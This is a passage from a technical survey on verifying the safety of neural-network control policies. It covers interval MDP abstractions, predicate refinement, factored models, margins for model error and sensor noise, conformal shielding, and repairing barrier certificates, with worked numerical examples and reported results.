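The simulated values for the unicycles differ slightly because each model produces its own controller. The upper bounds on success were between 0.96 and 1, much closer to the simulations than the guarantees were. Most of the looseness in these tests was therefore in the guarantees, which made the agent look more dangerous than it was. Judged by the interval MDP's guarantee with the coarsest noise ranges, the controller for the three-variable unicycle would have seemed nearly useless, but it succeeded in 87 per cent of simulated runs.

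Older methods add a separate error margin to an ordinary MDP. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) gives a standard formula for this margin, which grows in proportion to the horizon. A margin of 0.01 per step becomes 0.07 after seven steps and 1 after a hundred. The margin applies in both directions, so it gives both a lower and an upper bound, but over long horizons neither bound excludes any value.

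### Checking that failures share a start

The bound of 0.19 was too high because the model combined failures from different starting states. Vinzent and colleagues check for this error directly. Their method bounds the probability of ever failing from the worst starting state. Where the probabilities of the environment's responses are unknown, it assumes those that make failure most likely.

Its abstract states come from *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions on the variables, such as x + y ≤ 1. States with the same answers to all the predicates form one abstract state. Ten predicates can therefore distinguish up to 1,024 abstract states, whose borders may slope. The program begins with the condition that defines failure and adds predicates as it needs them:

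1. Build the abstract model. Include an action in an abstract state only if the policy picks it in at least one state there, which a solver checks against the network.
2. Compute the highest failure probability from any abstract start. This is an upper bound. If it is no higher than the threshold, the policy is safe.
3. Otherwise, collect paths that end in failure, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the threshold.
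4. Check that the environment allows each path, that enough of the paths can begin from one common start, and that the policy would follow them from there.
5. If every check succeeds, the policy is unsafe, and the total is a lower bound. If one fails, add predicates that rule out the error and return to step 1.

In probabilistic verification, a counterexample usually has to be a set of paths, because a single failing path is rarely probable enough to violate the probability bound. Non-probabilistic verification needs only one failing path.

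Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the program finds three possible paths, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.05. Their total, 0.24, exceeds the threshold. But the 0.12 path can begin only at x = 4 and the 0.07 path only at x = 6, while the 0.05 path can begin at either, so the highest total from any one starting point is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. Checking separately that each path is possible and then adding all three probabilities would wrongly reject the policy.

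The program then adds a predicate, x ≤ 4, that separates the two starts. If there are no other failing paths, the bounds fall to 0.17 on one side and 0.12 on the other, and the policy passes.

Checks that involve the network are slow, so the program first tests the paths without it. The final check is whether the policy follows all the selected paths from a common start. The program runs this check on only one promising set of paths, so it may miss a real counterexample in some rounds. It still reaches the right answer eventually, because each refinement separates states that the model had combined, and the number of states is finite.

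To find bounds instead of testing a single threshold, the program moves the threshold in steps of 0.05 until the upper and lower bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

### What the two-sided method settled

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 cases of stacking blocks, solving sliding puzzles and delivering packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. Some of the results were:

| Task | Units per layer | Bounds on the worst failure probability | Time |
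|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| Four blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| Six blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| Eight blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Delivering packages | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | reached the limit |

In 10 of the 16 cases that the program finished, the lower bound was at least 0.95, so the policy almost certainly fails from its worst start. An upper bound of 1 alone would not have shown whether the policy or the analysis was at fault.

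Ten of the unfinished cases ended with bounds of 0.1 and 1, from which we can conclude little about the policy. In five others, the bounds were less than 0.3 apart. One difficulty is the number of paths the program had to collect, which exceeded 10,000 in eight of the 32 cases because each path was so improbable.

General-purpose programs for probabilistic models did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five of them, including PRISM, which MOSAIC uses. Only one of the five solved any case, and it took 180 seconds to solve a single case that the new method solved in less than 80. The general programs weren't designed for neural networks, so these results show the value of specialised checks rather than a flaw in those programs.

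The method does not produce a map of safe starts. A lower bound of 0.37 means that at least one start is that dangerous, but others may be safe. Running the program separately on parts of the starting set would give a map, but each part would need a full analysis.

The restriction to whole-number variables also excludes systems such as the cart-pole. The pole's angle varies continuously, and rounding it would change the system being analysed unless the model accounted for the rounding error. Continuous variables allow infinitely many states, so the argument that refinement must end no longer applies. Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work.

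### What each extra variable costs

A grid with ten cells per axis has 100 cells for two variables, 10,000 for four and a trillion for twelve, the number of variables in the quadrotor model from the sampling section. The number of transitions grows even faster, because an interval MDP may need probability bounds for every pair of cells, which is up to 100 million pairs for four variables.

Parallel computing helps only to a limited extent. Wooding and Lavaei's program, IMPaCT, divides the work among many processors, which can divide the running time by the number of threads. But one extra variable with ten cells multiplies the number of pairs by 100, which can cancel the gain from 100 threads. They report analysing a system with 14 variables, but that number means little without the number of cells. With two cells per axis, 14 variables would give only 16,384 cells, the same number as two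 variables with 128 cells per axis.

*Factored* models reduce the memory an abstraction needs for each cell. If random noise affects each variable independently, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of one probability per variable, and the model can store those separately. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) tested this in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* on a system with seven variables, each divided into eight intervals, which makes 2,097,152 cells. An ordinary interval MDP may need that many probability intervals for each starting cell, but the factored model needs only 7 × 8 = 56.

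The factored model used 2.3 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary one would have needed an estimated 70 terabytes. Building the factored model took about a minute, and computing the bounds took almost four hours. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten steps averaged 0.952 over the cells. Bounds for a factored model can also be tighter, because the model excludes some combinations that independent noise cannot produce.

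This seven-variable system was linear and had no controller, so the result doesn't show that the method can map the safe starts of a seven-variable neural network policy. Mathiesen and colleagues also tried a cart-pole whose motion was described by a neural network. It had only four variables, but even with 192,000 cells, the guaranteed probability of staying safe averaged 0.004. The gap between the lower and upper bounds on this probability averaged 0.76, so the low guarantee is not evidence that the system was dangerous.

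Factoring also leaves the number of cells unchanged. Twelve variables with eight intervals each would still make 69 billion cells.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds factored models from recorded transitions when the equations of motion are unknown. The method requires independent noise and known limits on how fast the next state can change with the current one. A factored model has fewer probabilities to estimate, so each estimate can use a larger share of the total allowance for error. On five systems with up to four variables, factored models raised the guaranteed success probability by up to 25 percentage points and cut memory use by a factor of up to 23, compared with unfactored models. The guarantees hold with a stated confidence because they depend on a sample.

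*DARSY* (2026), another tool that builds models from data, is designed to run many calculations in parallel but leaves tests on graphics processors and larger systems to future work. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), methods that divide the environment into discrete states have attracted less attention than methods that scale better.

### The largest cases so far

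The table gives the largest cases among the methods in this and earlier sections. They are hard to rank because their guarantees differ.

| Method | System | Policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New boxes at each step | Cart-pole, 4 variables, 7 steps | Network with 3 layers of 64 units | Every certified start |
| Fixed cells | Aircraft, 4 variables and the previous advice, 40 steps | Network that advises a pilot | Every start in the model |
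| Trained certificate | Tilt-rotor aircraft, 3 variables | Network trained with the certificate | Every chosen start |
| Predicates | Eight blocks, whole-number variables, no time limit | Network with 2 layers of 32 units | Worst start only |
| Factored interval MDP | Linear system, 7 variables, 10 steps | None | Every cell |
| Sampled runs | Quadrotor, 12 variables | Neural network | At most 1% of random runs fail, with 99% confidence |

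For continuous systems controlled by a neural network, the proofs in this table cover at most four or five variables. Sampling handles up to twelve, but its guarantees allow exceptions. Marzari and colleagues also identify scalability as the main obstacle to verifying whole runs, and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for this task. Without them, it is hard to separate progress in the methods from differences in the test problems.

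### Policies with memory

All the maps described so far are for policies that use only the current state or camera image. A *recurrent* network also keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises its past inputs. The hidden state usually starts each run at a fixed value, so a map of safe starts for a cart-pole would still have four dimensions. But the run itself would move through a much larger space. If the hidden state had 64 numbers, that space would have 68 dimensions, and dividing each axis into ten would give 10⁶⁸ cells.

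Many of those cells would describe memories the agent could never have. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) therefore trains a classifier to recognise the hidden states that can arise when the policy runs. It then samples from these states and estimates the share that would lead to an undesired action. The method covers one fixed observation at a time, such as an obstacle directly ahead. It could show that a robot's reaction depends on how it reached the obstacle, but it doesn't show which starting states eventually lead to a crash.

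Earlier methods either converted recurrent policies into finite models or traced their runs backwards. Marzari and Marchesini explain that the finite models grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state, and that the backward analysis requires known, deterministic motion.

*Transformers*, the networks behind most language models, pose a further problem because they process a history of varying length and, unlike ReLU networks, are not built from straight-line pieces. Marzari and colleagues' survey lists both recurrent and transformer policies as open challenges. The one transformer tool in its table checks single decisions, and the survey marks it as not ready for reinforcement learning. None of the table's tools for whole runs handles recurrent or transformer networks.

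The survey doesn't cover language-model agents. The 2025 work on language models in finite environments comes closest to mapping the safe starting states, since its analysis could be repeated for each one. But it needs a separate prompt for each state, so it can't cover a continuous range of them. Box methods don't carry over directly either, because a prompt turns the state into text. Nearly equal positions, such as 0.999 and 1.000, can become quite different sequences of symbols, so a small box of states doesn't correspond to a small box of inputs.

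## What faults, noise and a wrong model do to the boundary

A region is certified for a particular model, but a real machine may have different faults, noisier sensors or slightly different motion. We can calculate exactly how these differences move the boundary on the line from the first section. The horizon is two steps and the threshold is 0.18 throughout.

### The rate, pattern and kind of fault

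Let q be the probability that an action sticks, which was 0.2 until now. An inner start fails within two steps with probability q. An outer start fails if its first action works and its second one sticks, so it fails with probability (1 − q) × q.

| Fault rate q | Inner starts | Outer starts | True region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | The whole line |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | Outer starts, ±1 and ±3 |
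| 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.177 | Outer starts, ±1 and ±3 |
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.182 | Only ±1 and ±3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Only ±1 and ±3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | Outer starts, ±1 and ±3 |

The outer starts stay safe until q passes about 0.235, then all become unsafe at once because they share the same failure probability. In most systems the failure probability varies from start to start, so the region would shrink from its edges instead.

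A higher fault rate isn't always more dangerous. Above about 0.765 the outer starts are safe again, because two doubled moves in a row take the agent to the other side and back. Certifying the outer region for a pessimistic rate of 0.8 therefore doesn't cover a rate of 0.5. The analysis has to include every rate that could occur.

The pattern of faults also matters. Suppose that in one run out of five the motor is faulty and every action sticks, while in the other four no action does. Each action still sticks with probability 0.2, but outer starts now never fail, however long the run, because they can fail only when a normal move comes before a doubled one. With a working motor, an agent that starts at 2.5 moves to 0.5 and then alternates between −1.5 and 0.5. With a faulty motor, it alternates between 2.5 and −1.5.

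The same rate of 0.2 is more dangerous if the motor never sticks twice in a row. For the rate to stay at 0.2 on the second step, an action that follows a normal one must stick with probability 0.25. An outer start then fails with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is above the threshold.

Other kinds of fault change the map again. In each row of this table, every action goes wrong with probability 0.2:

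| Fault | Inner starts | Outer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks, independently at each step | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Sticks for the whole run or not at all | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sticks, but never twice in a row | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Does nothing, independently at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Goes the wrong way, independently at each step | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The measured fault rate alone doesn't determine which starting states are safe. A model can represent lasting faults if its state includes the motor's condition and the fault probabilities depend on that condition. This adds a variable, and the analysis has to cover starting states with the motor in either condition.

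### A margin for a model that is slightly wrong

Often we know that the model's error is small but not exactly what it is. We can still bound its effect with the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) defines this as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If a motor sticks with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, the total variation distance between the distributions of the next state is 0.01.

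Suppose this distance is at most η at every step. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its model of the world, contains a proof that the errors at most add up. Imagine the model and the real machine running side by side from the same start:

1. We can draw their next states jointly, without changing either distribution, so that the two states are identical with probability at least 1 − η.
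2. As long as the runs have been identical, the policy picks the same action in both, so the same argument applies at the next step.
3. The probability that the runs first separate at a given step is at most η. The probability that they separate at all within k steps is therefore at most kη.
4. Runs that never separate either both fail or both stay safe.

The real failure probability is therefore at most the model's failure probability plus kη. The margin kη grows in proportion to the horizon, like the error margin that older methods add to an ordinary MDP. For seven steps and η = 0.01 it is 0.07, so a start can be certified on the real machine at a threshold of 0.18 only if its bound in the model is below 0.11. At a threshold of 0.05, no start can be certified because the margin alone exceeds the threshold.

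*RECREG* (2026), which overrides unsafe actions while an agent learns, uses a closely related result to work backwards from a chosen limit on the total error over H steps, allowing each step an error of at most that limit divided by H. A limit of 0.01 over seven steps allows about 0.0014 per step. Even if the fault rate were the only unknown, measuring a rate near 0.2 that precisely would take about 300,000 trial actions at 95 per cent confidence.

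The margin is cautious because it is calculated as if every error made failure more likely. On the line, outer starts have a failure probability of 0.16 in the model, which leaves room for a margin of 0.02. With two steps, η must be below 0.01, so the margin covers fault rates up to 0.21, while the exact limit is 0.235.

The limit η must also hold regardless of what happened earlier in the run. If the model gives each action a 0.2 probability of sticking, but the real motor is faulty for whole runs, then an action that follows a stuck one is certain to stick. The distance at that step is 0.8, even though the model's average fault rate is exactly right.

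A margin based on total variation is also useless when the motion is slightly but consistently off. If each action really moves the point by 2.01 instead of 2, the real next state never equals the predicted one, so the distance is 1. A better approach is to give the model a range of movements, such as 1.99 to 2.01 for an action and 3.98 to 4.02 for a doubled action. A start at 1.01 could then go over the edge when its first action sticks. A start at 2.98 could move to −1.01 when its first action sticks, and go over the other edge if its second one does too. In the worst case, the certified region on the right shrinks from between 1 and 3 to between 1.02 and 2.96. The points ±1 and ±3, from which the agent never failed in the original model, are no longer safe.

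### Misjudged starts and noise during the run

Sensor noise can make an agent appear to start inside the certified region when it is outside. If the sensor on the line is wrong by up to 0.2, a reading of 1.1 could come from a true position of 0.9, which is unsafe. An operator who accepts only readings between 1.2 and 2.8 can be certain that the true position is between 1 and 3.

This removes a fifth of the region on the line and much more when there are many variables. If the region is a box and each sensor's error is a tenth of the box's width, the accepted readings cover 41 per cent of the volume with four variables and 7 per cent with twelve.

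Shrinking the region doesn't protect against noise during the run, because the policy also uses the readings to pick its actions. The model has to include that noise. On the line, an error of 0.2 can reverse the agent's direction only when the agent is within 0.2 of the centre. From there, a normal move is safe in either direction and a doubled move fails in either direction, so the noise doesn't change the outcome. Errors larger than 1 would matter, because an agent at 1.1 could then move right and go over the edge.

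The less capable policy from the previous section is more sensitive to sensor error. It moves left only at 1.5 or above, and its safe starts on the right lie between 1.5 and 3. With a sensor error of 0.2, an agent at 1.6 may get a reading of 1.4, move right and fail, so the lower boundary rises to 1.7. If the operator checks the start with the same sensor and the policy then takes a new reading, the operator should accept only readings of at least 1.9.

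In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute such a region for systems that estimate their own state, for example from camera images. They combine the sensor, estimator and controller into one system whose only outside inputs are physical disturbances and estimation errors. For each starting state, they compute how close the system could come to failure if both inputs took their worst values throughout the run. The safe region is the set of starting states from which the system can't fail.

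For a neural network controller, the calculation needs lower and upper limits on the actions the network could choose when the estimate is wrong by up to a given amount. It then assumes the worst action between those limits. Lin and colleagues point out that a large enough assumed error will always cover every real one, but that increasing it makes the result more conservative. Their method doesn't use failure probabilities, so a very unlikely sequence of errors is enough to exclude a starting state.

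*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities instead. Its method, *conformal prediction*, uses the perception network's past errors to turn its estimate of the current state into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions, then permits an action only if it is safe enough in every state in the set.

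They tested this in a simulation of a small robot following the centreline of a taxiway. The system had 15 states, and its perception network learnt from camera images. Raising the required probability from 95 to 99.5 per cent made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But it also made the predicted sets larger, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was safe in every state of the set. At 95 per cent, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that trusted the network's single best guess, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

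Scarbro and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for whole runs with imperfect perception, which they leave to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes which states the robot visits, so images collected without it may no longer be representative. For perfect perception, they prove that if the shield limits the risk of each action to λ and the agent never gets stuck, the agent fails within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is about 0.96, so λ has to be very small for the bound to be useful over long runs.

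### Unknown noise and unknown environments

If engineers don't know how random disturbances are distributed, they can measure them and include the uncertainty of the measurements in the model. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues do this with an interval MDP in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025). For each action, they know a set that contains the next state before noise. They shift this set by each of 10,000 recorded noise values and count how often it lands entirely inside a given cell and how often it at least touches it. These counts give a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving to that cell.

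The limits come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to estimate a probability from a count. The same interval can be used to work out how much testing the line would need. In each row of the table, a fifth of the trial actions stuck. The last two columns give the highest failure probability consistent with the interval for an outer start.

| Trial actions | 95% interval for the fault rate | If the rate is constant | If the rate may change at each step |
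|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.127 to 0.292 | 0.207 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.176 to 0.226 | 0.175 | 0.186 |
| 10,000 | 0.192 to 0.208 | 0.165 | 0.168 |

At a threshold of 0.18, 100 trials are too few to certify the outer region. A thousand trials are enough if the rate is constant, but not under an interval MDP, because it allows the rate to take its lowest value at one step and its highest at the next. Ten thousand trials are enough in both cases.

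A model with many transitions needs wider intervals because all the intervals must be correct at once. Nazeri and colleagues divide a total 5 per cent chance of error equally among the transitions. With a million transitions and 10,000 samples, an interval around a probability of 0.2 would extend about 0.022 to either side, compared with 0.008 for a single transition. The method doesn't need the equations of motion, but it does need a limit on how fast the next state can change with the current one. The noise must also be independent from step to step and add to the motion. Nazeri and colleagues say the amount of data required limits the method to systems with few variables.

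If the equations are known and linear, a smaller model may be enough. In *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2024) first add a simple controller that steadies the system, then build the interval MDP from noise samples. This removed up to 90 per cent of the model's transitions with almost no loss of performance. Both methods design their own controller, so their guarantees don't apply to an already trained policy.

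Ma and colleagues combine conformal prediction with a calculation that follows sets of states forward, for trained policies in unknown environments. They first train a network to predict the next state. They record 1,000 new runs and measure how far the predictions were from the real states. They use these errors to choose a radius for each time step, so that a new run stays within the radius of its predicted state at every step with probability at least 0.9. Finally, they draw 2,000 new starting states and find the share from which the predicted states, enlarged by these radii, never touch the failure set.

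They subtract the first section's sampling margin, which is 0.03 here, from this share. They then multiply the result by 0.9 for the radii and by 0.95 for the confidence to get their lower bound on the probability of a safe run. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the bound is only 0.83. In the cart-pole task, their policy kept a high guaranteed probability for at least 50 steps. None of the five other training methods they tested had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

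The theorem assumes that the 0.9 probability holds from every start, but ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average over starts. The prediction errors could therefore be concentrated in the starts that pass. If a share v of starts passes, the lower bound on the probability of a safe run is then v − 0.1 instead of 0.9v. The difference is small when almost all starts pass, but when half pass, the bound falls from 0.45 to 0.40. The recorded runs must also come from the same policy and the same machine, in the same condition, as the runs the guarantee covers.

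### Using a region in operation

Before each run, an operator can check whether the current state is inside a certified region and refuse to start the agent if it isn't. This takes almost no computation, because the program only has to look up the state in a list of boxes or evaluate a certificate once.

The check covers only the certified horizon. With a fault rate of 0.2, an agent that starts in the outer region fails within two steps with probability 0.16. With probability 0.68 it ends the two steps back in the outer region, where it is certified for another two steps at the same risk. With probability 0.16 it survives but ends among the inner states, where it is no longer certified.

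The agent can also run everywhere, with a shield switched on only in the uncertified regions. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* because a shield that checks every action is slow. In their Particle World task, in which an agent moves around obstacles, a shield that was always on replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions but made runs take 31 to 40 times as long.

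They use ε-ProVe, the sampling method described earlier, to find boxes in which the policy appears to choose only acceptable actions. An exact verifier then checks each box and returns any with a counterexample to the unsafe group. This check took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network. About 60,000 unsafe boxes remained on average. The program merges them into fewer, larger boxes so that it can quickly test whether the agent is in one. Merging may cover some safe states too, but this only switches the shield on more often than necessary.

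The table shows the range over five networks for each task. The second task is navigation without a map. Running times are relative to the same network without a shield.

| Task | Time with a permanent shield | Share of steps with the partial shield active | Time with the partial shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.3% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

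Corsi and colleagues skipped exact verification for the navigation task to save time, so the regions found for that task have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee. The shield also needs a model of the environment, and if that model is wrong, the shield could allow a dangerous action.

These regions concern single actions. Combining a shield with a region certified for whole runs takes more care, because the bound on F(s, k) assumes that the original policy stays in control for all k steps, even in uncertified states. On the line, most runs from the outer region enter the middle on their first step. If a shield took over there, the agent would follow a different policy and the bound of 0.16 might not hold. One would have to verify the policy and the shield together.

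### Repairing a certificate when an obstacle appears

A new obstacle enlarges the failure set, so an old barrier certificate may no longer prove anything. The engineers could retrain the policy and the certificate from the beginning, but a single object changes only a small part of the state space. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, therefore draw a box around the new obstacle, with some room to spare, and repair the certificate only inside it. They try up to three repairs, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

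1. Keep the policy and change only the last layer of the certificate's network. The conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find suitable values if any exist.
2. If there are none, adjust the policy inside the box as well, solving the linear program again after each change.
3. If that takes too long, retrain both the policy and the certificate, but only inside the box.

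The linear program checks the conditions at a finite grid of points, with a safety margin that covers the states between them. A final check makes sure that the old and new certificates are compatible. Without it, a run could satisfy each certificate in its own area and still become unsafe by crossing from one area to the other.

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four control problems, adding five obstacles to each. It restored the guarantee in all 20 cases. Complete retraining had a limit of two hours and succeeded in only three cases, all of them with a single new obstacle. The repair was 17.3 times faster on average in those three:

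| Problem | Complete retraining | Repair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 seconds | 68 seconds | 22 |
| B2 | 1,310 seconds | 50 seconds | 26 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 seconds | 322 seconds | 3.5 |
| Pendulum | no result in 2 hours | 932 seconds | – |

The average covers a wide range, and three cases are too few to predict the gain for another system. The larger benefit is that the repair worked when retraining failed. Most later obstacles also took less time than the first, because the program could reuse the previous repair. For the pendulum, the time fell from 932 seconds to about 85.

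After five new obstacles, the repaired agents earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the original policy, which had no guarantee covering those obstacles. In 200 runs of problem B1 with three obstacles, the repaired agent succeeded every time and took 96 seconds of computation in total, while a shield succeeded in 97 per cent of runs and took 573 seconds. Lv and colleagues consider shields better suited to obstacles that soon disappear.

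When the box was 60 per cent of its standard size, the repair failed on both problems with reported results for this test, and at 140 per cent it needed local retraining. The method assumes that the motion is known and has no randomness, and that the agent's sensors have located the obstacle correctly. Even a repair that takes a minute is too slow for an obstacle directly ahead, so the agent needs another way to stop safely in the meantime.

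### Is a guarantee only as good as its model?

A common objection to all these methods is that a proof about a model doesn't make the real machine safe. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) describes a typical case, in which engineers train a drone's policy in a simplified simulation, as they often do, where the drone tilts instantly to any commanded angle. A real drone needs time to tilt, so a policy that never leaves the safe area in the simulation may leave it in flight.

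Rabiei and colleagues respond by calculating how much safety the simplification can cost. They assume that a low-level controller tilts the drone towards the commanded angle, and that a fraction α of the remaining error is left after each step. The difference between the simulated and real motion at each step is at most a constant L times the current error. Adding up these differences over the run, as in the derivation of kη, shows that the probability of staying safe falls by at most

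L × (e₀ + βD) / (1 − α).

Here e₀ is the initial error in the tilt, D is an upper bound on the total change in the commands, and β measures how much error each change adds. For example, if L is 0.5 and e₀ + βD is 0.06, the loss is at most 0.06 with α = 0.5 and 0.3 with α = 0.9. So the guarantee stays useful with a quick controller but loses much of its value with a slow one. Unlike kη, this margin doesn't keep growing with the horizon if the commands eventually settle.

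This answers the objection only for differences that somebody has thought of. The drone's fuller model may leave out wind or a cracked propeller. Widening the model's ranges to include everything imaginable would protect against more surprises, but it could leave no certified region.

With a model, the operator at least knows what to monitor. On the line, the operator can count how many of the last 500 actions stuck and stop using the region if the number reaches 118, a rate just above 0.235. If the true rate is still 0.2, the chance of reaching that number in a given set of 500 is only about 3 per cent. If the rate has risen to 0.3, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. The count would not detect other kinds of fault, such as a motor that had begun to turn the wrong way, so the operator would have to watch for those separately.

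Tests on real machines can also reveal errors that no one included in the model, but few such tests have been done. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) used a map of unsafe regions on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. When the policy's action would have brought the robot too close to an obstacle or an unsafe region, another program changed the robot's speed and direction as little as possible. The collision rate fell from 24.9 per cent to zero, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent.

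Those figures are averages over ten runs, and ten runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The simulations are stronger evidence. They included a boat subject to drift, sensor noise and outside disturbances, which had no collisions in 100 runs, ruling out rates above 3 per cent. But Marzari and colleagues tested whether their corrections prevent collisions, not whether a certified boundary is in the right place, and they didn't deliberately introduce hardware faults.

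A direct test would make a real motor stick at a known rate and start the agent many times on both sides of the boundary. If the true probability of failure from a given starting state is 0.16, showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 0.18 would take roughly 900 runs from that state alone.
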